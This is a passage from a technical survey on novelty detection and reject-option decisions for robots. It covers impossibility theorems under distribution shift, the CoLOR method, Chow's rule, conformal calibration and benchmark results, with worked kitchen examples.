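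Here $P_{T,[k]}$ describes the known things as they look in the new setting, $P_{T,k+1}$ describes the new class, and $\alpha$ is the new class's share. The difference between $P_{T,[k]}$ and $P_S$ is the background shift. The learner is given only the mixture, not $\alpha$ or the two parts.

The problem is easier under "label shift", where the known classes become more or less frequent but each keeps its appearance. Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that a learner can then solve it if each known class has some inputs that no other class, known or new, ever produces, a condition they call strong positivity. Suppose that 40% of mug images show a handle on the left, and no images of other objects do. If 20% of all images from the new home show such a handle, then half the objects there are mugs. The learner can estimate the share of bowls in the same way, then subtract the expected mugs and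 bowls from the collection to leave the new class.

The estimate goes wrong if mugs in the new home show a left-hand handle more or less often than they did in training. Lemma 1 of Chaudhari and colleagues turns this into an impossibility result. Once known things can change their appearance, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 50%, even if strong positivity holds and a perfect classifier exists. The proof needs only four possible images:

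| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs in training | Nearly all | None | None | A few |
| Bowls in training | None | Nearly all | A few | None |
| Objects in home A | None | None | Half, all known | Half, all novel |
| Objects in home B | None | None | Half, all novel | Half, all known |

Both homes have the same training data and the same unlabelled images, half of them image 3 and half image 4, so an algorithm has to treat the two homes alike. If it marks image 4 as novel, it makes no errors in home A but is always wrong in home B. More generally, a rule with an error rate of $\delta$ in one home has an error rate of $1 - \delta$ in the other, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Images 1 and 2 satisfy strong positivity, but they never occur in the new homes, so they don't help. Collecting more images doesn't help either, because the proportions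 stay the same.

### What makes the problem solvable

Two assumptions are enough for a learner with unlimited data:

- Separability: some rule available to the learner can tell the new class from the known ones without error.
- Support overlap: every appearance that known things have in the new setting also had some probability in training. Dim mugs may go from one image in a thousand to nine in ten, but they cannot start from zero.

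The four-image example satisfies support overlap, and in each home some rule separates the novel objects from the known ones. But the novel objects in home A produce image 4, which a few training mugs also produced. Novel objects must therefore be separable from the known things in the training data as well as from those in the new home.

The learner can then use the ratio $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, which compares how common an image is in the two settings. Suppose dim mugs make up 1% of the training images and 80% of the images from the new home. Their ratio is 80, which is large but finite. Candle holders had a probability of zero in training, so their ratio is infinite.

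With limited data, an image type that is missing from the training set may just be rare. If each image has a 0.1% chance of showing a dim mug and the builders collect 1,000 images, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows one. The learner would then have no evidence that dim mugs belong with the known things.

A moving robot can violate both assumptions. It may see a mug from an angle or under coloured light that the training data did not include, which breaks support overlap. It may also see a candle holder from a side that looks the same as a mug, which breaks separability while the robot stays there.

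### CoLOR

One way to estimate the ratio is to train a "domain discriminator", a classifier that distinguishes training images from images of the new home. The inputs it most confidently assigns to the new home are then taken to be novel. But the classifier is trained to pick out every image from the new home, including those of mugs, and the lamp may be a better clue for that than the candle holder.

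Chaudhari and colleagues prove that this can happen in an artificial problem with one known class and more dimensions than examples. Under their conditions, the discriminator's ROC-AUC is very likely to fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, while a simplified form of their method exceeds 0.9. These conditions are narrow, because they imply that the background shift is more than 2,000 times as strong as the signal marking the new class and that the learner has at least 65,536 unlabelled examples.

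Their method, CoLOR (Constrained Learning for Open-set Recognition), sets a quota. The network has to flag a certain share of the new images as novel while flagging as few training images as possible. Flagging dim images would fill the quota, but it would also catch the dim images in the training set. Flagging candle holders catches no training images. Since nobody knows the right quota, CoLOR tries several:

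1. Split both the labelled training images and the unlabelled target images into a part for training and a part for checking.
2. Train one network with a shared embedding, an output for the known classes and ten novelty outputs. Each novelty output has its own quota, from 2% to 45% of the target images.
3. On the images kept for checking, discard any novelty output that flags 1% or more of the training-set images. Keep the remaining output that flags the largest share of the target images.

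Suppose the robot has 1,000 images from a home, and 100 of them show candle holders. In the ideal case, the output with a 10% quota flags exactly those 100. The output with a 15% quota has to flag 50 more, and if the mugs in this home look like ordinary training mugs, it will also flag many training images. Step 3 therefore discards the 15% output and keeps the 10% one.

But if dim mugs made up only 0.5% of the training images, the output with a 45% quota could flag hundreds of them in the new home and still pass the check because of its 1% tolerance. CoLOR would select that output because it flags the most images. Wald and Saria's 2023 error bound for an earlier form of the method reflects the same weakness. The bound grows with how common an event can become in the new setting after being very rare in training, which is what happens to dim mugs in a home with a dim lamp.

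CoLOR also needs time to collect images in a new home and train on them before it can flag anything there, but the robot may come across the candle holder on its first evening. A camera taking ten images a second records 65,536 images in under two hours, but the examples counted in the theorem must be independent, and successive images are not. The figure of 65,536 comes from an artificial problem and is not a minimum for real homes.

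A more practical limit is that new things are rare. Chaudhari and colleagues report that all the methods they compared with CoLOR failed when the new class made up less than 1% of the target data. If a robot handles 100 objects a day and meets a candle holder once a week, candle holders make up only about 0.14% of what it handles. CoLOR also assumes that all the images come from one fixed mixture, but a robot may collect its images in the kitchen and then drive into the cellar. CoLOR therefore suits a robot that can look around for days before it touches anything unusual, and is little use for the first unfamiliar object.

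### Limits that remain without any drift

The scores in the previous section use no data from the new setting. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study that situation and make it easier in one respect, because known things look the same in use as in training. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the average error of a rule $h$ on known inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its average error on novel ones. If novel inputs have a share of $\alpha$, the overall risk is

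$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The researchers call novelty detection learnable over a set of possible situations if some algorithm, trained on known data only, gets as close as desired to the lowest risk that its family of rules allows. It must do so in every situation in the set, with the same guarantee for all of them, as the training data grow. The builders don't know $\alpha$, so the guarantee has to cover every value of it. Fang and colleagues prove that this requires a "linear condition":

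$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that the rules can reach or approach. The condition means that a single rule must be nearly the best for both known and novel inputs.

The condition fails when the two groups overlap. For example, undrifted mugs might be centred on 0 and candle holders on 2, with the robot rejecting everything above a cut-off. In a home where half the objects are candle holders, the best cut-off is 1.0, and the robot is wrong 16% of the time. In a second home, where a tenth are candle holders, the best cut-off is 2.1, with 7% errors. Using 1.0 in the second home gives 16% errors, and using 2.1 in the first gives 28%. The training data contain only mugs and are the same for both homes, so the learner must use the same cut-off in both. Fang and colleagues conclude that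 no algorithm can learn novelty detection over all possible situations, unless all its rules put the line between known and novel in the same place.

Removing the overlap doesn't always help. Suppose the rules can accept only one interval, and the known objects lie between 0 and 1 and between 3 and 4. Any interval containing them all also contains a novel object at 2. Rules that accept two intervals would solve this case but fail when the known objects form three groups. In general, learning fails if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. This result also requires that, for any given point, some rule can reject it, and that there is no limit on how many points a rule may accept. Standard neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which normally guarantees that ordinary classification is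 learnable.

The same work also shows that, for fully connected networks and groups that do not overlap, novelty detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but no training set comes close to covering all the possible images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

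A more useful result applies when builders have a limited number of known datasets. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each dataset, one rule can come as close as desired to the best result both on the known data and on every kind of novelty that might occur. Builders can make this condition easier to meet by narrowing down what the robot might encounter. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

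The ROC-AUC does not depend on how common novel inputs are, so it avoids the trouble caused by $\alpha$. But *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for it, because the best ranking depends on the new class. Ranking objects by the feature itself gives an AUC of 0.92 if candle holders are centred on 2, but 0.08 if they are centred on −2. Ranking by distance from 0 is a compromise that gives 0.86 in both cases, and there is no way to tell from mugs alone which ranking to choose.

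Some negative results about out-of-distribution detection depend on a strict definition of learnability. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) separates uniform learnability, where one amount of data suffices for every situation, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the situation. Several of these results become positive under the looser definition, although detection can remain unlearnable even when known and novel inputs never overlap. With only a non-uniform guarantee, a robot's builders may not be able to tell when they have enough data, because they may not know which situation they are in.

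All these theorems assume that known things in use follow the training distribution. This assumption fails when a robot enters a home with a different lamp. The impossibility results remain just as worrying, because they hold even in the easier case where the assumption is true, but the positive results no longer apply without modification.

### Why a perfect density model can still fail

A density model only approximates the true distribution of the training data, so better models might seem to be the answer. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the detector has the exact density and show that it can still rank objects wrongly. Their argument starts from a principle: with unlimited data, two descriptions that carry the same information should lead to the same verdict. Density violates it. If an invertible function $f$ turns a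 feature $x$ into $z = f(x)$, the density changes to

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

With several features, the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant replaces $|f'(x)|$. This is the factor by which $f$ scales volume near $x$. The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

For example, let $x$ be the brightness of a mug image on a scale from 0 to 1, with density $2x$, so that bright images are common. A camera might store $x^2$ or $x^4$ instead, and taking a root would recover $x$. For $z = x^4$, the derivative is $4x^3$, so the density of $z$ is $2x/(4x^3) = 1/(2x^2)$.

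| Stored value | Density at $x = 0.1$ | Density at $x = 0.9$ | The 5% of mugs with the lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.2 | 1.8 | The darkest, with $x$ below 0.22 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | None, since all are equal |
| $x^4$ | 50 | 0.62 | The brightest, with $x$ above 0.97 |

A robot that rejects the 5% of mugs with the lowest density would reject the darkest mugs if brightness is stored one way and the brightest if it is stored another way, even though the mugs are the same in every row and each density is exact.

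Le Lan and Dinh prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Under mild conditions, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible map that makes the density equal to that score. Training the embedding to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't remove the problem. In two or more dimensions, some map leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen outlier. The proof first makes the distribution uniform, then twists a small region to exchange the two points, with the twist fading out towards the region's edge.

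Stretching or rotating the whole embedding doesn't change Mahalanobis distances, because the covariance matrix changes with it. A curved map such as $x^4$ can still change the order of the distances.

High density also differs from typicality, as in the earlier example with 512 dimensions, where almost no mugs lie near the centre of their cluster. A typicality test accepts an input if its log-density is close to the average:

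$$\left|-\log p(x) - H(p)\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H(p)$, the entropy, is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the data. At the centre of the mug cluster, $-\log p(x)$ is 256 below that average, or 16 standard deviations, so the test rejects an input there. But the test still depends on density and so on the choice of representation. If the robot stores $x^2$, every mug image has the same density and the test accepts everything between 0 and 1.

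A density ratio does not depend on the representation. It divides the density of the known things by a background density, which describes what else the robot might encounter. A change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the background density is 1 for every brightness $x$. The ratio at $x = 0.1$ is then 0.2, and after the change to $x^4$ it is still $50/250 = 0.2$. However, someone has to supply the background density, which requires a guess about the novel things. The unlabelled images that CoLOR uses serve a similar purpose to the background density, and they replace part of the guess with data from the new home.

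A moving robot also changes its own representation. When it drives from a window into a dark hallway, automatic exposure changes how the camera turns light into pixel values. A density that was exact for the training images then describes a mapping from objects to pixel values that the camera no longer uses.

### Kinder cases than the worst one

Impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but detection may still work in a particular kitchen. Fang and colleagues note that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice. They expect detection to be learnable when novel images differ clearly from known ones in both content and style. A traffic cone on the table might meet that condition, but a candle holder shaped like a mug does not.

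Le Lan and Dinh also concede that engineers rarely design features that hide anomalies. Other researchers working at the same time assumed that known and novel inputs never overlap, and blamed the observed failures on badly estimated densities. Le Lan and Dinh correctly reply that even slight Gaussian noise makes the distributions overlap everywhere. But the amount of overlap matters far more to a robot than whether any exists, and it can be negligible. If two clusters with a spread of 1 lie 10 apart, a cut-off halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one object in a million.

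Builders can get some idea of that amount before a robot enters a home. Chaudhari and colleagues, whose method still did well in a test with imperfectly separable new classes, suggest temporarily treating known classes as unknown and checking how well the system detects them when they make up different shares of the data. A builder could treat bowls as unknown and dim the lights in the same trial, but this tests only the changes the builder thought of.

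The theorems also treat each input as fixed, but a robot can move its camera. A candle holder that looks like a mug from the side may show its wax from above.

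## Theory: when to act, ask or stop

A robot that cannot tell a mug in dim light from a candle holder still has to decide whether to reach for the object. The rule for such decisions comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision and gave separate weights to a wrong answer, a refusal to answer and a correct answer. Highleyman (1962) writes the usual ordering as $c > c_0 > 0$, where $c$ is the penalty for an error, $c_0$ is the penalty for a refusal and a correct answer has no penalty.

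### Comparing the cost of acting with the cost of stopping

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot's action fails, $C_F$ the cost of a failure and $C_A$ the cost of abstaining. Acting costs $p\,C_F$ on average, so the robot should act if

$$p\,C_F < C_A, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{C_A}{C_F}$$

A robot should accept more risk in acting when stopping is more dangerous. Suppose that spilling a full mug over a laptop is a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and a safe stop is a loss of 10 because someone then has to clear the table. The robot should act if the risk of failure is below 1%. Now suppose the arm is already holding the mug above the laptop, and stopping there has a 9% chance of causing the same spill. The expected loss from stopping is then 10 + 90 = 100, so the robot should carry on if the risk of failure is below 10%.

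For a classifier, this is known as Chow's rule, after *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for an error that costs 1 and a rejection that costs $c$:

$$\text{reject } x \text{ if } \max_y P(y \mid x) \le 1 - c$$

With $c = 0.01$, the classifier answers only when it gives the label a probability above 99%. A robot instead needs the probability that its action will fail, since it may mislabel a candle holder and still lift it safely.

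Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the rule only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. A robot with a 1% risk limit makes the same decision at a risk of 30% as at 90%. But the robot's risk estimate must be accurate near 1%, and that takes a lot of evidence. A robot would have to complete 299 similar attempts without a failure before its builders could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

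*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best if the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if the robot's estimates are accurate for bowls but half the true risk for mugs, then to stop at a true risk of 1% it should stop at an estimated 1% for bowls and 0.5% for mugs.

Many builders will struggle to assign a numerical penalty to a spill. Franc and Prusa (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare the formulation that uses such penalties with two that do not. One fixes the error rate among accepted inputs and accepts as many inputs as possible. The other fixes the share of inputs to accept and minimizes the error rate among them. All three lead to a rule that accepts inputs whose expected error is below a threshold and, where needed, chooses at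 random for inputs exactly on it.

### What a novelty alarm is worth

A novelty score $s$ doesn't appear in the rule. It can only affect the decision by changing the probability of failure:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid s) = P(\text{novel} \mid s)\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{novel}, s) + P(\text{known} \mid s)\,P(\text{fail} \mid \text{known}, s)$$

Suppose 1 object in 100 is novel, and a detector flags 85% of novel objects and 6% of known ones. Out of 10,000 objects, it flags 85 of the 100 novel ones and 594 of the 9,900 known ones, so only about one alarm in eight is correct. Suppose also that the robot fails with 40% of novel objects and 0.5% of known ones, whether or not the detector flags them.

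| | Share of all objects | Chance that the object is novel | Chance that the action fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 6.8% | 12.5% | 5.4% |
| No alarm | 93.2% | 0.16% | 0.56% |

If a stop costs 10, the robot should stop at every alarm, because 5.4% is above the 1% limit. Seven in eight of those stops are for known objects, but the average cost per object still falls from 8.95 to 5.93. If a stop costs 100, with the same detector and objects, the limit rises to 10% and the robot should ignore the alarms. Stopping at them would raise the average cost to 12.04.

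If the robot handled novel objects as well as known ones, the chance of failure would be 0.5% whether or not the novelty detector raised an alarm. Even a perfect detector would then be useless for this decision, although it might still help the robot choose which objects to ask about and learn.

### Combining doubt about the label with novelty

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the input is familiar but the model still can't work out the answer, and more training data may not help. For example, if a camera can't see how full a mug is, more pictures from the same angle won't show it. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training examples.

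Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, work out how to weigh the two reasons against each other. Novel inputs have a share $\pi$ of everything the system receives. Let $r(x)$ be the expected cost of acting on $x$ if it is known, and $g(x)$ the density of $x$ among novel inputs divided by its density among known ones. There are three more costs: $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting a known input, $\varepsilon_2$ for acting on a novel one and $\varepsilon_3$ for rejecting a novel one. At a given $x$, known and novel inputs occur in the proportion $(1-\pi)$ to $\pi g(x)$, so acting is cheaper than rejecting if

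$$(1-\pi)\,r(x) + \pi g(x)\,\varepsilon_2 < (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_1 + \pi g(x)\,\varepsilon_3$$

Dividing by $1-\pi$ and rearranging gives their rule, which is to act if

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < \varepsilon_1$$

Without novel inputs, $\pi$ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. The possibility of novelty affects whether the robot answers but does not change which known label it would choose.

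In the kitchen, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_3$ are both 10, and acting on a novel object has an average loss of 400 (40% of 1,000). The left side of the rule becomes $r + 3.94\,g$. The table compares this rule with two simpler ones. Under the first, the robot stops when $r$ exceeds 10. Under the second, it stops when $g$ exceeds 1.27, the best cut-off for an object with the average known risk of 0.5%.

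| Object | $r$ | $g$ | $r + 3.94\,g$ | Known risk alone | Novelty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mug | 2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | Act | Act | Act |
| Overfull mug | 15 | 0.1 | 15.4 | Stop | Act | Stop |
| Candle holder | 2 | 20 | 80.8 | Act | Stop | Stop |
| Odd mug, easy to grip | 1 | 2 | 8.9 | Act | Stop | Act |
| Slightly odd mug, hard to grip | 8 | 1 | 11.9 | Act | Act | Stop |

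The last mug passes both simple rules, but the two risks together are too high.

The theorem assumes that acting on a novel input leads to a greater loss than rejecting it. This is reasonable when the system assigns labels, but it may not hold for a robot that can lift most novel objects. If the robot fails with 5% of them and stopping has a loss of 100, acting on a novel object has an average loss of 50, so the robot should not stop just because an object is novel.

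Franc and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic data. They required each method to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. A score based only on doubt about the label couldn't meet this requirement. The combined score mislabelled 13.3% of the known inputs it accepted, against 15.7% for novelty alone. Both had the same ROC-AUC for separating known from novel inputs, 0.88, so that measure doesn't show the difference in labelling errors.

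Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form and show how badly a rule based on confidence alone can perform. Suppose every object on the table looks equally like a mug and a bowl. A classifier trained on those two classes gives each 50%, whether the chance that the object is actually a candle holder is 1% or 99%. A threshold on confidence must therefore accept all of these objects or reject all of them.

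All of this takes $g(x)$ as given, but the builders have to estimate it without knowing what the novel objects look like. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) extends the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues to this combined problem, showing that no algorithm can learn the best rule from known inputs alone without assumptions about the data. The paper proposes training a domain discriminator on unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is in use, with a correction for the known inputs among them. The correction assumes that known things look the same as in training, so a dim lamp can mislead this discriminator too.

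A rule that compares successes with failures can avoid this problem. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, use a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that the best score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the classifier gets right and $p_w$ the density of those it gets wrong. It makes no difference whether an input is known, novel or dimly lit. The odds of success are this ratio times a constant, so a threshold on the ratio is also a threshold on the probability of failure, as in Chow's rule.

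One method computes the squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to past errors and subtracts the squared distance to past successes. An object at a distance of 5 from the successes and 9 from the errors scores 81 − 25 = 56. One at a distance of 2 from the successes and 1 from the errors scores 1 − 4 = −3. An ordinary novelty score would rank the second object as safer to act on because it is closer to the successes, but this method ranks the first as safer. Its reported results on image and text classification are better than those of existing methods. To use it on a robot, someone must first collect failures that resemble the ones the robot will have later.

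A novelty detector that screens images before they reach the policy is an example of what Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector. It is easy to add to an existing system and works with any predictor. But it has no access to the predictor's output, so it can't combine the two kinds of doubt and typically detects only novelty.

### Six hundred checks in one episode

A robot that checks ten images a second makes 600 checks in a minute. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

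$$1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%$$

A detector that is correct on 99% of its checks of known inputs would still interrupt nearly every one-minute episode. To limit false alarms to 5% of episodes, the builders would have to lower the false alarm rate to about 1 in 11,700 checks.

Real checks are not independent. If neighbouring images are so similar that 600 checks amount to 60 independent ones, the chance of a false alarm falls to 45%. If all 600 always agree, it falls to 1%. The rate per check is therefore a poor guide to how often the robot will interrupt its work.

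Builders could require three alarms in a row before the robot responds. If the checks were independent, this would cut false alarms to about 0.06% of episodes. But a reflection that triggers a false alarm in one image will probably trigger one in the next two, so the real benefit may be much smaller. Waiting for three alarms also delays the robot's response. Sinha and colleagues ask how many missed detections in a row will make a robot fail, and how it could tell before it is too late. The answer depends on the robot's speed and surroundings as well as on the detector.

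### Conformal prediction, for images and for episodes

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to the percentile method of setting a threshold, without assuming any shape for the score's distribution. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses it to give error guarantees to classifiers that can abstain. As before, the builders sort the novelty scores of known inputs that the network did not train on. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, they add one to the number of scores, multiply by 95%, and round up if the result is not a whole number. With 99 scores, this gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so they use the 95th smallest score as the threshold.

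If the new input comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score, even one made of random numbers, although a random score would detect only 5% of novel objects.

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 calibration inputs that the builders might have collected. With any one set, the actual rate will usually be between 2% and 9%, and only more calibration data can narrow that range. The 5% is also an average over conditions, so if one kitchen in ten is dim, the robot could raise false alarms half the time in dim kitchens and never in bright ones.

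The same procedure works for the 600 checks if each episode has a single score. The builders run 99 successful episodes, record the highest novelty score in each and use the 95th smallest of these scores as the threshold. In a new episode of the same kind, the chance that at least one of the 600 checks exceeds the threshold is 5%. The checks within an episode can depend on each other in any way, because the procedure ranks only whole episodes.

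With the higher threshold, the robot misses more novel objects. If the scores are normally distributed and the checks are independent, the threshold rises from 2.33 standard deviations above the mean to 3.76. A novel object that raises the score by four standard deviations would trigger an alarm in 95% of single images at the lower threshold and 59% at the higher one.

The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures, since the calibration used only successes. With 99 failed episodes, the builders could use the fifth smallest maximum instead, and the robot would miss only 5% of similar failures. But they would first need 99 relevant failures, and would no longer control the false alarms.

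### When the new home differs from the calibration data

The guarantee depends on the new episode being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A dim lamp breaks this condition, just as it made the fixed threshold for single mugs unreliable. If it raises normally distributed episode scores by two standard deviations, false alarms rise from 5% to 64% of episodes. Calibrating on 10,000 laboratory episodes wouldn't help, because the extra data would only give a more precise estimate of scores in the laboratory.

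Weighted conformal prediction corrects this when the builders know how the conditions have changed. It weights each calibration episode by how common its conditions are in the new home divided by how common they are in the laboratory. Suppose 10% of episodes are dim in the laboratory and 90% are dim in the new home. A dim calibration episode then has a weight of 9 and a bright one a weight of 1/9. The weights of nine dim episodes and 90 bright ones add up to 91, and a new dim episode brings the total to 100.

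The method has to allow for the new episode scoring higher than all the others, and that episode has 9% of the total weight, so no finite threshold can guarantee 5%. With ten times as many calibration episodes, its share would be about 1% and the method would work. But if the laboratory has no dim episodes, no weighting can help.

Another approach adjusts the threshold as the robot works. After a false alarm it rises by 0.95 of a step, and after an episode without one it falls by 0.05 of a step. The total change over $T$ episodes is

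$$\text{step} \times (\text{number of false alarms} - 0.05\,T)$$

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the false-alarm rate must approach 5%, whatever happens to the lighting. But with a step of 0.1 and a range of 5, the rate can still be about five percentage points off after 1,000 episodes. The robot also has to learn which alarms were false, and once it stops, it can't observe whether the action would have succeeded. If it treats every alarm as false, it will learn to ignore novel objects even in a home full of them.

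Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, allow the new environment to respond to the robot's actions in an arbitrarily different way. Their method isn't conformal. It uses demonstrations with recorded actions from the training environment, plus recordings from the new one that show an expert's progress but not the expert's actions. The basic version works as follows:

1. Find the policies that agree with all the training demonstrations, and choose one of them to control the robot.
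2. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a few of the others as validators.
3. Let the robot act as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop it at the first disagreement.

The policies all learned from demonstrations in bright kitchens, so they agree there. In a dim kitchen, some may reach left and others right, which shows that the demonstrations did not determine what to do there.

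The method needs surprisingly few validators. Suppose it draws 20 validators and one rival policy at random from the same pool. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the robot's policy, so the rival disagrees before all 20 validators at most 1 time in 21. Goel and colleagues use an argument from game theory to extend this bound to every rival, including the expert's unknown policy. The validators therefore stop the robot too late at most 5% of the time, on average over the recorded episodes. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

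By contrast, checking each step separately multiplies the number of demonstrations the analysis requires by the square of the episode's length. For a 600-step episode, that is a factor of 360,000.

The guarantee is that the robot rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the new one, it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. A robot that stops immediately in every new kitchen could satisfy both conditions. The analysis also ignores any harm that occurs after the robot stops, so it suits a robot that can safely abandon its task better than one holding a full mug.

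### The safety of the whole robot

Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge the whole robot rather than the accuracy of one learned component. A component can make many errors without endangering the robot, but a single error at the wrong moment can endanger it. They therefore call for measures of uncertainty that account for the robot's task. For example, a small error in the estimated position of a mug matters more when the gripper is about to close than when the robot is crossing the room.

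If the fallback fails with probability $q$, the risk for the whole robot is

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{no alarm and the policy fails}) + P(\text{alarm}) \times q$$

In the earlier example, a robot without a detector has an accident with 0.90% of objects. With the detector, the accident rate is 0.53% plus 6.8% of $q$, where $q$ is the fallback's failure rate. If the fallback fails more than 5.4% of the time, the detector makes the robot less safe, even though its alarms are as accurate as before.

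The builders have to measure $q$ in the situations that trigger alarms. A fallback that uses the same camera as the policy may work well in good light and fail under the dim lamp, where most of the alarms occur. Sinha and colleagues note that fallbacks may need redundancy or other sources of information. They suggest comparing the policy's grasp with one from a more traditional method, or using extra sensors to estimate whether the grasp will work.

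A robot can also prevent some alarms through the actions it chooses. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. They consider provable safety virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions, and they say few researchers have studied how to certify a monitor together with its fallback.

### What each way of abstaining requires

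| Response | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | A safe state that the robot can reach in time | A drone stops its rotors in the air |
| Slowing | Lower speed reduces the harm or gives the robot better information | Twenty more images show the same reflection |
| Asking | A person who answers in time and can see the problem, and a safe way to wait | Nobody answers while the arm holds a hot pan |
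| Switching controller | A second controller that works from the current state and doesn't share the fault | Both controllers rely on the same dark image |

Chow's comparison extends to more than two choices, and the robot should take the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose a failure has a loss of 1,000, a safe stop has a loss of 10, and slowing down has a loss of 3 for the extra time but halves the risk of failure. The robot should then act at full speed if the risk of failure at that speed is below 0.6%, slow down if it is between 0.6% and 1.4%, and stop if it is higher. If slowing reduced the risk by only a fifth, it would never be the best choice.

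Slowing down can also keep the other choices open. Suppose a drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared and its monitor takes half a second to raise an alarm. At 10 metres per second it needs 15 metres to stop, and at 5 metres per second it needs 5. If the drone can recognise a tree only within 10 metres, it can stop in time only at the lower speed.

Asking a person lets the robot finish the task if the action turns out to be safe. If getting a reliable answer carries a total loss of 8, asking is better than stopping. If the person replies only half the time and the robot otherwise has to stop, the average loss rises to 13, and the robot should stop without asking. Requests may also queue up when one person helps many robots, as can happen with robotaxis.

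Switching to a backup controller can keep the robot working without a person, and some physical robots do this. The alarm that triggers the switch has to come while the backup can still succeed, because a backup that can carry a mug safely may be unable to catch one that is already slipping.

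## Tests on stored images and recordings

A test on stored data needs no robot. Researchers take a collection of labelled images, leave some classes out of training, and check whether the detector gives images of the omitted classes higher novelty scores than new images of the classes it was trained on. Anyone can repeat the test on the same images, so different methods are easy to compare.

For a long time, the standard tests were small. A network learned six of the ten classes in a set of handwritten digits, house numbers or tiny photographs, and the other four served as novel classes. The hardest version had 20 known classes and 180 novel ones. None of these tests deliberately changed how the known classes looked.

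### Accurate classifiers are better at rejecting

Meyer and Drummond compared the distance to the nearest training example with older scores on photographs of cars, flowers and birds. Half of the photographs showed classes the network had not seen. One of the older scores, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters each image to push the softmax scores of known and novel inputs further apart. The table gives the ROC-AUC for each method.

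| Score | Cars | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| ODIN | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Distance to the nearest training example | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The lead is less impressive once a threshold turns the scores into decisions. Of the bird images, the nearest-example rule got 68.4% right and OpenMax got 68.9% right.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) tested whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could match methods built for open-set recognition. They ran the softmax baseline and two versions of a leading method, ARPL, on the standard tests. For each class, ARPL learns a point that represents everything outside the class, so an image far from that point probably belongs to the class. Across methods and datasets, the ROC-AUC for detecting novelty rose with accuracy on the known classes (correlation 0.95).

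Some of that correlation may come from the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits, while both tasks are harder with small photographs, so almost any method would seem to follow the trend. A second experiment avoids this problem by using the same 1,000 known classes throughout, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Vaze and colleagues chose 1,000 novel classes that are close in meaning to the known ones and 1,000 that are more distant. Across very different kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets, a single family of networks, it was 0.99 for the close classes and 1.00 for the distant ones.

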